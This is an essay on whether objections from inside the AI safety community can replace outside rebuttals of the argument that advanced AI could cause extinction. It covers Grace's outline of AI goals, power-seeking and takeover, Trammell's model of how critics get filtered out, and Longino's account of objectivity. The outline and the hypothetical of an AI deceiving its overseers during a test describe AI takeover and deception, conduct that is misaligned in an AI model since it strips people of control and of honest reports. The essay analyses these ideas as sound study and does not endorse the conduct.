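# Whether critiques from inside the AI safety community substitute for outside rebuttals

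## What is being asked, and who counts as an insider

According to the AI risk argument, advanced artificial intelligence is likely enough to cause human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control, to deserve serious concern. The argument has given rise to a research field, AI safety, and to a literature of objections. Much of the careful criticism comes from people who take the danger seriously themselves. It is an open question whether their criticism can substitute for a rebuttal by someone who rejects the argument.

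The physicist Michael Nielsen spent months working out what he thought about the danger from superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and ended up worried. In the first footnote of *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he lists four books that argue for extraordinary risks. He is "somewhat surprised" to have found nothing of similar depth arguing that the risks are mostly of ordinary kinds which humanity knows how to handle, and names three short pieces instead. People often assert this view as obvious, he writes, and too often their rebuttal is only ridicule.

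Of the three pieces, only *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) comes from outside AI safety. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun wrote this brief opinion piece for *Scientific American*'s blog network. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies where AI is heading, wrote *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) and concluded that the risk is still "a reasonable concern". *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* (2019), by the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, lists eight rules of thumb by which a busy colleague might dismiss the worry (doomsayers have a poor record, the idea comes from science fiction, and so on). Krueger wrote them in a newcomer's voice and added that many reflect serious misunderstandings.

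Krueger had already complained about the shortage. In February 2019 he posted *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"* on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the AI safety debate. His most important point, he thought, was "We have no good critics." He knew of nobody who was both qualified to refute the arguments and seriously invested in doing so. He wrote that prominent machine-learning researchers such as LeCun and Andrew Ng found the arguments obviously wrong, and so saw no reason to engage beyond saying that. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a similar observation in *Book Review* (2019), about Tom Chivers's *The AI Does Not Hate You*. He described it as nearly the only book on the community around LessWrong in which an outsider asks whether the community's ideas are true, while others asked how odd or offensive they are.

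These reports deserve some suspicion because sympathisers wrote them and decided what counted as good. In the comments under Krueger's post, one reader said a serious critic should know the arguments in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the field's standard text at the time, and should expect to answer replies and stay for years. Those demands are fair, but the reader also wanted "seriousness of trying to solve the problem", and compared this to how people would behave if they knew aliens would arrive in thirty years. A critic who thinks no such threat is coming can hardly meet that standard. Another commenter, who sometimes wrote sceptical pieces, said the frustrating part was getting anyone to respond. The first reader went back to one of those pieces and found an old comment where they had apologised for not commenting more.

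The shortage has eased since Nielsen wrote. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a long essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which treats AI as broadly the same kind of technology as electricity or the internet. They expect its effects to unfold over decades, and they regard catastrophic misalignment (an advanced system acting disastrously against its makers' intent) as by far the most speculative of the risks they examine. They followed the essay with one on policy, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), and a book project. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that is very worried about AI risk, took the 2025 essay seriously enough to dispute six of its theses in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, after its staff held three debates with Narayanan and Kapoor. Nielsen's footnote therefore needs amending, though perhaps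 less than the essay's length suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor say that they are stating a worldview, and they leave out point-by-point replies because these would have made the text several times longer.

### The argument in three steps

Anyone who wants to rebut the AI risk argument must first choose which version to rebut. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), written for the company Mechanize, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu complain that there is "no standard argument to respond to". Grace pieced together an outline of the argument from reading and many conversations in the field, and it is as good a version to rebut as any other.

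The argument begins with the claim that if people build superhuman systems, any given one will probably be goal-directed. Grace uses "superhuman" to mean somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Goal-directed systems are economically valuable because an owner can give them an objective and leave the strategy to the machine. Training may also produce them unintentionally. Grace adds the "coherence arguments", which suggest that a system with some tendency to pursue goals will tend to become more consistent in pursuing them.

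The next step in the argument is that those goals will be bad for us, about as bad by human standards as an empty universe. Even if humanity agreed on a good goal, nobody has a usable way to give it to a powerful AI system. A slightly wrong goal may be as deadly as a very wrong one, since most goals give whoever holds them a reason to gather resources and control. It is also easy to find goals that serve their owner for a while and become ruinous later. Grace's example is an AI told only to maximise a company's revenue.

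Finally, such systems will prevail. They might destroy humanity quickly, through exceptional skill at technology and strategy or through repeated self-improvement. Or they might acquire power and resources year by year until people no longer control the future.

The conclusion needs all of these steps, so a critic who refutes one has stopped this version of the argument. But a step is harder to refute than it looks, because the reasons given for it are often alternatives. For example, a proof that rapid self-improvement is impossible would not rule out the slow route to power. A commenter under Krueger's 2019 post called the case "highly disjunctive" and suspected that some outsiders reject the whole field after encountering a single line of argument.

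The favoured reasons have also changed over the years, a point on which Krueger agreed with Garfinkel. Krueger thought that by 2019 the case made by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, rested increasingly on two newer worries: that a trained system might develop an objective of its own, and that machine-learning systems acquire flawed copies of human concepts. One of Nielsen's fears, which Grace's outline doesn't cover, is that a superintelligence might discover a cheap recipe for mass destruction and that someone would use it. This could happen without an AI turning against people, so refuting all of Grace's premises would not rule it out.

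Zador and LeCun's critique misses the argument in Grace's outline, where a machine seeks power because power helps with almost any goal, not out of instinct. They argue that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. In their view, animals got that drive from natural selection, and AI systems never went through natural selection, so a machine has no reason to want to take over the world. They cite female Asian elephants, which are clever and cooperative and keep no clear hierarchy. They also write that intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it", which assumes that people will be able to set the goals, and that is what the two sides dispute. Their piece is a short column for the general public, so it is a poor measure of what outsiders could do with more room.

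### Where the line runs

An insider works in AI safety, or takes part in its discussions, and accepts that the risk deserves serious work. An outsider does neither. An insider critique is an insider's published objection to one of the argument's premises. An outside rebuttal is a developed case against the whole argument by someone who rejects its conclusion, so the two differ in scope as well as authorship.

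A text alone doesn't reliably show which side its author is on. Krueger is an insider, and more alarmed than Grace, but a reader who knew only his eight heuristics might take him for a sceptic. In November 2025 he was hiring for Evitable, his new nonprofit, and publishing a post called "AI is not inevitable". In 2026, after more than a dozen years in the field, he wrote that the world needs a way to stop developers from building AIs that might "go rogue and kill us all".

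Ben Garfinkel is also an insider, though very different in temperament. In his 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, which prompted Krueger's complaint, he argued for "measured skepticism" to an audience of effective altruists, whose charitable movement funds much AI safety work. In a later question-and-answer thread, where his topics included the case for prioritizing AI, he introduced himself as a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's institute at Oxford and one of the field's founding institutions.

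Others fit neither definition. The economist Robin Hanson has argued with AI safety researchers for years without accepting their sense of urgency. Commenters under Krueger's post suggested him as the missing critic, but one found his frame of reference so distant that it was hard to get anything useful from the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor began as outsiders but have since debated insiders in public, which makes their status somewhat more like Hanson's. Nielsen accepts the risk and thanks Grace and several AI safety researchers for conversations, but he calls his essay his first deep look at the subject and thinks the arguments on both sides are weak.

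### Two jobs for a rebuttal

A rebuttal exposes errors in an argument. It also lets people without the time or training to check the reasoning see whether the argument has withstood serious criticism. A critic may do one of these without the other.

Grace's list is useful mainly for finding errors. She went through the premises and marked where the reasons given seemed too weak, so readers learn which parts of the argument to challenge. She also says that the list contains the arguments that occurred to her, that it is not a literature review, and that some of the gaps can probably be filled. A bystander who sees her end at "reasonable concern" cannot tell where a determined opponent would have ended. If a hostile expert spent a year trying to refute the argument and published the failure, the bystander would learn a good deal, even though the expert had found no errors.

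A bystander can learn more from a lack of good objections when people have tried harder to find them. A reader of Krueger's post asked when the lack of knowledgeable critics should count as evidence for a position. Somebody replied with the example of 2 + 2 = 4. Nobody has a good objection to it, and so many people rely on it that a flaw would have come to light. For a claim that few people know or care about, there may be good objections that no one has noticed or bothered to write up.

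Suppose, for illustration, that the argument has a fatal flaw and that each capable critic who makes a serious attempt has a 20 percent chance of finding it. If ten critics try independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. A bystander who was initially 50 percent confident that the argument is sound, and who assumes a sound argument would always survive, should then be about 90 percent confident. If nobody has tried, the bystander should stay at 50 percent. This calculation requires the critics' attempts to be independent. If the flaw lies in an assumption that all ten share, each one's chance of finding it is close to zero, and their failures should hardly raise the bystander's confidence. The risk of such a blind spot is the main reason to care who the critics are.

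Several things could explain why outsiders rarely attempt rebuttals, even if the argument is weak. Krueger points out that people have limited attention, so a researcher who uses rules of thumb to filter out strange claims may be acting sensibly. Nielsen remarks that "the sky is not falling" is an unpromising subject for a serious book. He also thinks that the question is hard to argue well from either side. A convincing, detailed route to extinction would itself be dangerous to publish, and any route that a human can describe in full does not need a superhuman intelligence to carry it out. Believers therefore have a respectable reason to stay vague, which leaves critics with fewer specific claims to rebut. Under those conditions, strong rebuttals would probably be absent whether the argument is right or wrong.

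People give three answers to whether insider critiques can replace outside rebuttals. Some think insiders are enough, because the people who know the argument best are the most likely to find its faults and have good reason to want them found. Others think insiders can never be enough, because people who join a field and stay in it tend to share the assumptions that most need challenging. A third group, including Barnett and colleagues, wants empirical evidence instead of further argument, because they think only tests can settle the matter, whoever the critics are.

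## The case that insider critics are enough

Insiders who criticise the AI risk argument stay with the problem, hear the new objections and remember what became of the old ones, while outsiders usually write an article and go back to other work. Rob Bensinger, then in research communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew this contrast in 2023. He wrote that people may have put more effort into arguing against the risk than for it, but that the effort against it was shallower. The arguments that win a casual dispute or fill a popular-science column differ from those that people find by working on a question full-time. If he is right, the best objections will come from inside the field, and someone outside it who has read them has missed little.

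### Knowing the current argument

In the comments on Krueger's 2019 post, *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, Raemon, who helps run LessWrong, reported having stopped paying much attention to critics of AI safety because they didn't seem to know the basic arguments. Raemon thought the best internal criticism came from people such as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who roughly accept the case in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* but "disagree a lot on the particulars".

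Disagreements within the field are hard to see from outside. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts about how they expected human-level AI to play out and what might go wrong. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. But the interviewer met more opposition to such views than expected, and concluded that the field is more divided than an outsider might infer. An outsider who refutes the traditional view may therefore be refuting what part of the field already doubts.

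Even a well-connected critic can argue against outdated views. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who puts the chance of doom at around 10 percent, has spent years near the groups he criticises. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), he objects to very high estimates of the risk. He admits that he is largely reacting to a worldview he absorbed from those groups between 2016 and 2019, one "which nobody might hold now".

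Insiders do know more about the state of the debate, but their knowledge is less reliable when they decide whether an objection has been answered. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had estimated the risk by multiplying the probabilities of successive premises. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that this method biases the result downwards. Sempere felt pressure in his own circle to accept that Soares had settled the matter, though he wanted to give some weight to both the reply and Carlsmith's estimate. Bensinger agreed with Soares that reasoning in stages like this is not reliable in general, but he thought it too strong to say that Soares had "debunked" the idea that a disaster requires several separate things to go wrong. Members of Sempere's circle knew about the reply, as an outsider might not have, but some of them apparently overrated it.

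The current version of the argument can also be hard to pin down. In the discussion under Sempere's post, one commenter complained that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had misunderstood the paperclip story, a thought experiment about a machine that pursues paperclips at the expense of everything else. The commenter then conceded that her version was faithful to the one in *Superintelligence*, the book Raemon had proposed as a test of whether a critic knows the arguments. A critic could evidently pass that test and still be accused of misunderstanding them.

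### Wanting to be wrong

Insiders also seem to have strong reasons to look for a refutation. If the argument fails, they are safer than they thought and can spend their careers on something else. Bensinger cited his employer's history as evidence that its staff had not simply believed what suited them. The institute originally aimed to bring about advanced AI as fast as possible. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, became alarmed when he looked harder at his assumption that the technology would turn out well. Peter Thiel, an early donor who had liked the institute's optimism, stopped giving once he found it too gloomy.

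This is good evidence about the founders, who reached an unwelcome conclusion at some sacrifice. It is weaker evidence about people who joined later, when those who shared the worry could find colleagues and paid work. Bensinger himself thought that by 2023 effective altruists had an incentive to hold "medium-sized" probabilities of disaster, because their leaders and largest funders were very worried. He added that the incentives in machine learning, a much larger profession, mostly favour denying that the technology is dangerous.

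The relief may depend on why the forecast was wrong. Violet Hour, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, had noticed people predicting disaster and adding that "it would be a huge relief if I'm wrong!" Such people surely want the disaster not to happen, and would be glad to learn that they had made a reasonable forecast that luckily failed. Violet Hour doubts that they would be as glad to learn that the forecast was unreasonable, because that would reflect badly on their ability to reason, and perhaps on the worth of their projects and their community. Violet Hour does not think pessimists reason worse than other people, and notes that there are plenty of incentives to believe rosier things.

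If this is right, insiders will look harder for some kinds of good news than for others. They would welcome a new technique that makes AI systems easier to control, because their original worry would still look sensible. They would find it harder to accept an objection that a premise never had much support. Outside rebuttals are mostly of the second kind, so insiders are probably least motivated to look for the objections they would need to raise to replace outsiders.

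Two funders have offered money to people who could correct their views. One was the Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which in September 2022 offered prizes to anyone who could change its mind about AI. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) gave Nick Beckstead's estimate of a 15 percent chance that, if AI able to do any human job arrived by 2070, humanity would lose control of it and suffer extinction or a similar disaster. An analysis that moved this figure down to 7 percent or up to 35 would earn $500,000, and one that moved it below 3 percent or above 75 would earn $1.5 million. The fund's staff thought others had "inadequately scrutinized" the judgements behind their spending, so they at least did not regard existing criticism as enough.

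They also wrote that entrants could reasonably doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on the field would admit to a mistake. They therefore planned a second jury, made up of superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts), who would read a selection of the entries and could recommend prizes for work that the fund had passed over. Disagreement between the juries would have given some indication of how much the fund's commitment to the argument affected its verdicts. But FTX filed for bankruptcy, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note that contestants were very unlikely to receive any money.

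By then the contest had attracted both insiders and others. LessWrong's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page lists Grace's counterarguments alongside an essay in which Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that AI will change the world but won't take it over through superior long-range scheming.

Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work that has since become Coefficient Giving, ran its own contest the following year. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports 135 submissions. The winning entries were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges, who were the funder's own employees. Replying to a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, Schukraft said readers should not assume the entries had moved the judges' views "a ton". The funder was willing to pay for criticism it disagreed with, which counts in its favour, but the small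 change in the judges' views could mean either that the objections were weak or that the judges were hard to persuade.

### The thousandth argument

Bensinger defended insider criticism most directly in a reply to Sempere, who had complained that no community had put as much effort into finding arguments against AI risk as one small community had put into finding arguments for it. Bensinger accepted, for the sake of argument, that the imbalance might be tenfold, but wrote that it would matter far less "when you're digging for the 1000th new argument than when you're digging for the ...". After decades of debate, he argued, few arguments remain to be found, so a reader can weigh the available ones directly without worrying that everyone has missed something huge.

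A simple model shows when this works. Suppose people find a given argument at a rate v per unit of effort, so the chance that someone has found it after E units is 1 − e^(−vE). Suppose also that they spend 50 units looking for reasons to worry and 5 looking for reasons to relax. If the arguments on both sides are easy to see, with v = 1, people find more than 99 percent of each kind, and the tenfold imbalance has almost no effect, as Bensinger says. If the arguments are of a kind that people seldom think to look for, with v = 0.01, they find about 39 percent of the reasons to worry and about 5 percent of the reasons to relax. If equal numbers exist on each side, the known reasons to worry will then outnumber the known reasons to relax by roughly eight to one.

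The reply therefore assumes that the search covers every kind of objection. People in the field may have considered a thousand arguments of the kinds they usually think about and almost none of other kinds. Bensinger might answer that academics, journalists and machine-learning researchers have searched too, but he had described the effort to rebut the argument as shallow. If outsiders have not looked hard enough to find the good objections, their failure to find them is weak evidence that none are left.

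The field's own search for counterarguments seems to focus on objections to single points in the usual argument. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a LessWrong post, classifies the positions that imply nobody need worry about extinction from superintelligence. It treats most of them as disputing one point in the usual argument and taking the rest as given. Its author warns that this may leave out positions that depend on several things at once. A critic who thinks the usual argument divides up the problem wrongly would be hard to place in this scheme.

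Krueger noticed in 2019 that critics often start from very different assumptions, and that some won't estimate the probability of future events. Beckstead and colleagues did not require entrants to share their idea of probability, but they said that dissenting experts who seemed comfortable with it would be more likely to persuade them. A critic whose main objection is that nobody can put meaningful numbers on these events would therefore have started at a disadvantage.

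Sempere had also published a comparison with religion, in which a member of his forecasting group remarked that full-time Christian apologists far outnumber their full-time opponents, so the balance of arguments often looks slanted towards belief. Bensinger replied that effective altruists and the LessWrong community are much more inclined than apologists to look for flaws in their own arguments. He offered as evidence a list of reasons not to be extremely pessimistic, which he had written for friends in 2018 and later made public.

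Bensinger's list is a real concession by someone who thinks the danger is very high. It has eighteen entries, two of them withheld, and he warned readers that it was one-sided. His reasons include humanity's good record with technical problems and how little work anyone had yet done on this one. But all sixteen visible entries are reasons to think people might solve the problem, and none disputes that there is a dangerous problem to solve. The list shows that Bensinger looked for reasons for hope, but it is much weaker evidence that he had looked for faults in the premises.

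The comparison with apologists also does not depend on anyone being dishonest. The same forecaster wrote that selection alone would make one side look stronger "even to the fair-minded" people who had ended up there. Bensinger may be right that insiders are unusually good at checking the arguments in front of them, but they still need someone to supply the arguments that are missing.

### The critic who stays

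Another weakness of outside criticism is that critics may not stay to defend their objections. An objection may look devastating until somebody replies, and if its author has moved on, nobody learns whether it holds up against the reply. Raemon wanted serious critics to be "in it for the long haul", treating the first critique as one step in an exchange and expecting the field to answer. When another reader suggested deadlines of a few weeks or months for responding, Raemon thought this too specific and cared more that critics should expect to have "skin in the game 2 years later".

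This demand is sensible, and insiders meet it almost automatically because they already work on the subject. Outsiders have to make a special effort, as Narayanan and Kapoor have with their debates and second essay. But the demand makes sense only if someone replies to the critics, and the sceptic who commented on Krueger's post had found replies hard to get.

Even after years of argument, the other side may not think a critic has understood. Robin Hanson's long argument with AI safety researchers would seem to satisfy the two-year test, yet in September 2025 Raemon named him as an example of a critic whose replies had missed the point. Raemon was commenting in a discussion under *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025), a LessWrong post about why the people who follow an argument to the end mostly believe it. Raemon recalled holding back at first from the case for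 AI risk because it was complicated and clever people might have made a false conclusion persuasive. Raemon's mind changed over four years, partly from reading the critics, who "didn't seem to even understand or address the main points".

Bad replies can be evidence for an argument if a wrong argument would probably have drawn good ones. The evidence is weaker when critics often write badly whether or not the argument is sound, as people do when they have little time for a subject. If replies look poor 90 percent of the time when an argument is sound and 80 percent of the time when it is flawed, ten poor replies would raise a reader's confidence in the argument from 50 percent to about 76 percent, provided the judgments of the replies were independent of each other.

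Raemon made all ten verdicts, so they were not independent. A reader who shares an argument's mistaken assumption will tend to dismiss any reply that challenges it as beside the point, and will repeat the error with the next reply. For example, Raemon was the commenter who in 2019 found Hanson's frame of reference too distant, but nobody could tell from Raemon's account alone whether Hanson had missed the main points or denied that they were the main points. If the ten verdicts are either all right or all wrong, they are worth no more than one, and the reader's confidence should rise only to about 53 percent.

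Noosphere89 agreed that poor engagement by critics counts in an argument's favour, but thought such debates give very limited evidence because the selection of who engages is so strong and so hard to remove. A second judge with no stake in the argument, like the Future Fund's superforecasters, would help with the problem of one reader judging every reply. Raemon's view of the critics had meanwhile improved, since some now engaged with most of the real points and a few had suggested different ways of seeing the problem that might change what people should do about it. But Raemon wrote that none had shown, "in a way that makes any sense to me", that AI was not extremely risky.

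## The case that insider critics share the argument's blind spots

Noosphere89 had started that discussion to publicise an argument by the economist Philip Trammell. Trammell thinks that when most people who know a case in depth believe it, the reason may simply be that the doubters left early. In his account, someone meets an unusual claim and hears a first round of arguments for it. His examples of such claims are that AI safety research is the most valuable use of charitable money and talent, and that Sikhism is true. How compelling the arguments seem depends on their real strength plus a random error, which averages zero across people. People who find the arguments too weak drop out. The rest tell the believers what still seems wrong with the claim, hear a second round in reply, and decide again whether to continue.

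Suppose a thousand people start a series of five rounds, 80 percent of people accept each one, and a person's errors are independent from one round to the next.

| Round | Hear it | Accept it | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| 2 | 800 | 640 | 160 |
| 3 | 640 | 512 | 128 |
| 4 | 512 | 410 | 102 |
| 5 | 410 | 328 | 82 |

About 410 people reach the last round and 328 of them believe the conclusion, so a newcomer who asks those who have heard the whole case will find that 80 percent believe it. But if someone picked people at random and made them sit through all five rounds, only about 33 percent (0.8^5) would accept every step.

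The doubters also look weaker one at a time than they do together. The 672 doubters left at five different points, and 80 percent of people would disagree with any one of them about the step that put them off. Trammell thinks this makes believers feel extremely secure, since almost everyone who knows the reply to a given sceptic's objection thinks the objection fails. Sempere had heard something similar from keen believers in AI risk. As he paraphrases them, each newcomer has a personal reason for rejecting their theory, and they can win over all of them, but only by talking to them individually. Believers would find this if every objection were a confusion, but they would also find it in Trammell's model.

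### Why a sound argument looks the same

None of this counts against the AI risk argument. If all five steps were true and a fifth of listeners misunderstood each one, the table would be the same, but the people who left would have been wrong to leave. Most people accept each step and most reject the conclusion, a pattern political theorists call the discursive dilemma, and we cannot tell from the numbers alone which majority to trust. One forecaster Sempere quotes makes the same point with evolution. Its defenders were right, and they too once kept large collections of replies to creationists, much like those Christian apologists keep for their critics.

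Suppose the third step has a flaw, and only half of those who hear it accept it. Then 320 people leave at that point, 256 reach the last round, and 205 of them believe, which is 80 percent again. The share of believers among people who have heard everything depends only on the share who accept the final step, so a survey of the people who stayed would not reveal the flaw. To detect it, someone would have to notice how many left at step three and ask them why.

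A weak step can even protect later steps from criticism. In a comment exchange with Noosphere89, 1a3orn compares this with advance-fee fraud, in which an implausible opening story drives off wary targets before they can waste the swindler's time. If only half of the thousand accept the first step, about 295 people will go on to object to a later one, compared with 472 in the original table. 1a3orn thinks an abrasive leader can have the same effect, because fewer people read the leader's work and followers then remark that nobody can refute it. Belief systems may filter out critics in this way whatever their members intend, and Noosphere89's version assumes that everyone involved is looking for the truth.

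The table is calculated as if each person's errors were independent, which is unlikely. Someone with a taste for abstract argument may accept several steps for the same reason. Suppose half of the thousand accept each step 95 percent of the time and the other half 65 percent of the time, which keeps the average at 80. About 44 percent of a random sample would then accept the whole argument, more than if errors were independent. But about 82 percent of the people who reach the last round come from the more sympathetic half, and only a tenth of those who hear the final step reject it. In the extreme case, where each person accepts either every step or none, 80 percent of a random sample would believe the argument, and no critics would remain after the first round. Correlated errors can therefore make the field's view more representative of the public's while leaving the field with less internal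 criticism.

### Where insiders' objections should fall

In the original table, 82 people hear the entire case and still disagree, all of them objecting to the fifth step. The 488 people who reject one of the first three steps never hear the fourth. If insider critics come from those who accepted the early steps, their objections should cluster on the later ones, even though a random sample would object to each of the five steps equally often.

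"Early" here refers to the order in which people meet the argument, which may differ from the order in Grace's outline. Her first step is about goal-directed systems, but by then a reader has already had to accept that superhuman systems are feasible, that present methods might lead to them, and that general reasoning can reveal something useful about how they would behave. The people who leave at such points, according to a forecaster in Sempere's essay, include neuroscientists who doubt that adding layers to a neural network will produce the relevant abilities, machine-learning engineers who find progress slow, and policy specialists who expect the technology to be basically safe by default. AI progress since then has made the first two objections look much weaker, so the filter evidently removes bad objections as well as good ones.

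Grace is a problem for the simplest form of the prediction, because she is an insider who questions goal-directedness, her own first premise. But an insider can doubt an early step without rejecting it. The filter removes people who thought the step was hopeless, so some insiders should still object to early premises, but their objections should leave the conclusion standing, as hers do.

In a reply to Noosphere89, Charlie Steiner suggested a different model, in which people take in all the arguments at different speeds and eventually get fed up with the whole subject. Steiner thought this changed little, which is probably true of the proportion of believers who remain, but it does change what to expect from critics. If people leave because of a general impression, their departures are not tied to particular steps in the argument, and the objections of those who stay should be mild but need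 not be about late steps.

There is some evidence that insider critics are mild. The forecaster notes that Ben Garfinkel and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, whom people in the field consider among its more sceptical members, both still think AI is a very big deal. The forecaster takes this as a sign of how far the discussion of AI risk has moved from informed opinion elsewhere. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because anyone who stopped thinking the risk deserved serious work would no longer count as an insider, which makes insider critics somewhat mild by definition.

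### The case nobody writes

People whose first reaction is that the risk must be below one in a million are unlikely to spend years as dissidents in AI safety, so the forecaster in Sempere's essay infers that the strongest case for scepticism will probably never appear. If believers asked such people on the spot for their reasons, the answers would probably be poor and the believers would have good replies. But if the same people had to work on their arguments for years, their case might be much more competitive with the best that believers have produced.

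The essay's example of an argument that is hard to answer is Thomas Aquinas's five proofs of God's existence. A reader who eventually rejected the proofs recalls needing some time to understand them and then to see why they fail. The same reader says the proofs were useful for reassuring doubting Dominican priests because the subject is complex and hard to grasp. A visitor who can't refute an argument in an afternoon has therefore learned very little about whether it is sound.

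Defenders of any view can say that the best case for it has yet to be written. The forecaster accepts that the problem is general and describes a spectrum from evolutionary biology to Time Cube, a notorious crank theory from the early web. The forecaster places AI risk somewhere in the range where selection is "a significant consideration", which is sensible but vague. The forecaster also suggests checking whether better-informed people drift towards one side, as better evidence than anyone's sense of winning the argument. In Trammell's model, selection distorts that evidence too, unless those people did not choose how much to learn. A fair test would recruit people before they had shown any interest and pay them to hear the whole case.

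Sempere's essay is partly an exception to the pattern it describes, because he objects very early, to the practice of building long chains of reasoning with imperfect concepts. He thinks many of the arguments he absorbed came from imagining AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a rational learner, or a far stronger version of Eurisko, a program from around 1980 that could revise its own rules. He expects some of these worries to carry over to modern deep learning, but he is not sure which.

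His analogy is a tax on the value of land. The supply of land is fixed, so the tax should not distort anyone's decisions, and many people have found this reasoning convincing. But somebody has to measure what the land is worth, and that may introduce inefficiency. A critic who checked the reasoning one step at a time could easily approve all of it, because the problem is in a concept that every step uses.

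Even so, he calls the risk important, so his essay is another mild critique from an insider, or at least a near-insider. He also expected the imbalance he complained about to affect the essay itself. He had spent a few days writing it, and he thought the AI safety community could easily spend a few weeks of combined effort arguing against it.

### Assumptions that everyone shares

The filter could produce a group of people who find the same things obvious. The philosopher of science Helen Longino argues in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996) that data support a hypothesis only in light of background assumptions, so the same data can support different hypotheses when people bring different assumptions to them.

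Suppose that an AI system deceives its overseers during a test. Researchers who assume that behaviour in tests reveals lasting goals would take this as evidence for the second step of the AI risk argument, that such systems will have bad goals, while those who assume that the system was continuing a story the test had set up would take it as evidence about the test's design. A group whose members all make the first assumption could check the data and the logic thoroughly without finding anything wrong.

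Longino's remedy is criticism among people with different points of view. Colleagues can catch one scientist's peculiar assumption because they don't share it, but if everyone in a group holds the assumption, no member can catch it this way. She warns that some discussion merely spreads one subjective view through a community. To prevent this, a community needs public forums for criticism, beliefs that change in response to it, public standards for judging it, and equality of intellectual authority. These conditions are meant to stop any set of assumptions from dominating through its "commonality or invisibility".

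AI safety does well at providing forums for criticism, since much of the debate happens on websites where anyone can read the objections. It is harder to judge how well the field changes its beliefs. The favoured reasons for worry have shifted, but Open Philanthropy's contest seems to have changed its judges' views little. Longino also wants equal authority, meaning that any consensus should come from a dialogue in which all relevant perspectives are represented, without the influence of economic power. That is hard to demonstrate in a field whose largest funders hold strong views on the question.

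Longino's condition about standards partly supports both sides. A community has to attend only to criticism that bears on its goals, so Raemon is entitled to ask critics to address the main points. But Longino also says that people who don't share all of a community's standards may judge its work, and that the standards themselves are open to criticism. Insiders therefore can't require critics to feel their urgency about the problem, or accept their habit of putting numbers on it, before listening to them. Equality also doesn't mean that everyone has the same authority on every question regardless of training.

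Stephanie Solomon, whose dissertation starts from Thomas Kuhn's history of science, argues that professional hierarchy, as well as shared assumptions, limits where criticism arises and what form it takes. Science for the People's *The Deep Sociality of Science* points out that replacing an assumption that people have exposed and contested can lead to new ideas. So an outsider might improve the field's thinking without refuting the argument.

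Longino gives a philosophical account of what objectivity requires. She does not estimate how often a like-minded group misses a serious error, or how many dissenters would be enough.

### What happened in philosophy of religion

Philosophers of religion are a useful comparison, because they study arguments for a conclusion that many of them accepted before they started. *Method and Madness in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy of Religion* (Kraay, 2013) cites a survey of 1,803 philosophers with doctorates. Overall, 16.3 percent accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 69 percent of the 101 specialists in philosophy of religion.

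In *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, De Cruz (2018) gives reasons to doubt that the arguments for God look better to those who know them best. She analysed answers from 139 philosophers of religion, 61 percent of them theists, about why they had entered the field and whether their beliefs had changed. Some 44 percent mentioned their religious upbringing, identity or experience as a reason for specialising. Seventeen had gone from belief to unbelief and 13 had gone the other way. If studying the arguments had produced the theist majority, conversions to theism should have outnumbered losses of faith. Most of the theists seem to have already been theists when they entered the field.

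These figures come from volunteers whom De Cruz recruited through a mailing list and blogs, so the survey would miss people who changed their minds and then left the subject. Many of the respondents who lost their faith did so as undergraduates, often before they could have become specialists. De Cruz also expects that respondents underreported the influence of upbringing and other non-philosophical factors, because they may be unaware of some of them and like to see themselves as guided by reason.

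She cites experiments in which theists responded more favourably to arguments for God's existence, and atheists to arguments against it. The influence could also run the other way, with people adopting a belief because its arguments seem strong to them.

The philosophers Paul Draper and Ryan Nichols have accused philosophy of religion of widespread bias. Kraay reports that they draw on research which found that sophisticated people with strong existing beliefs are the most prone to confirmation bias. One remedy they propose is for philosophers of religion to argue against their own positions more often, which amounts to asking for more insider critique.

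Kraay was not persuaded that they had shown the bias. They accused many religious philosophers of recklessly asserting certain doctrines but gave no names, and asserting a doctrine is not reckless just because unbelievers find it incredible. He wanted them to show which inferences were bad and why. The same standard is fair for AI safety. The make-up of the field is a reason to look for errors, but a critic still has to find one.

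The filter may well be stronger in AI safety than in philosophy of religion. An atheist can spend a whole career on arguments about God, and a quarter of De Cruz's respondents were atheists or agnostics. But AI safety exists to reduce a danger, so a researcher who decides that the danger is negligible has much less reason to stay, even without social pressure.

### Outsiders pass through a filter too

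Insiders can reply that outside critics are no more a random sample than insiders are. Outsiders whom the argument persuades tend to stop being outsiders, so unanimity among those who write rebuttals is no more informative than agreement among those who stay in the field. In the original table, 360 of the 672 doubters leave in the first two rounds, before hearing answers to the objections they would have raised next. Their objections should cluster on early premises, and many will attack versions of the argument that the field has already improved.

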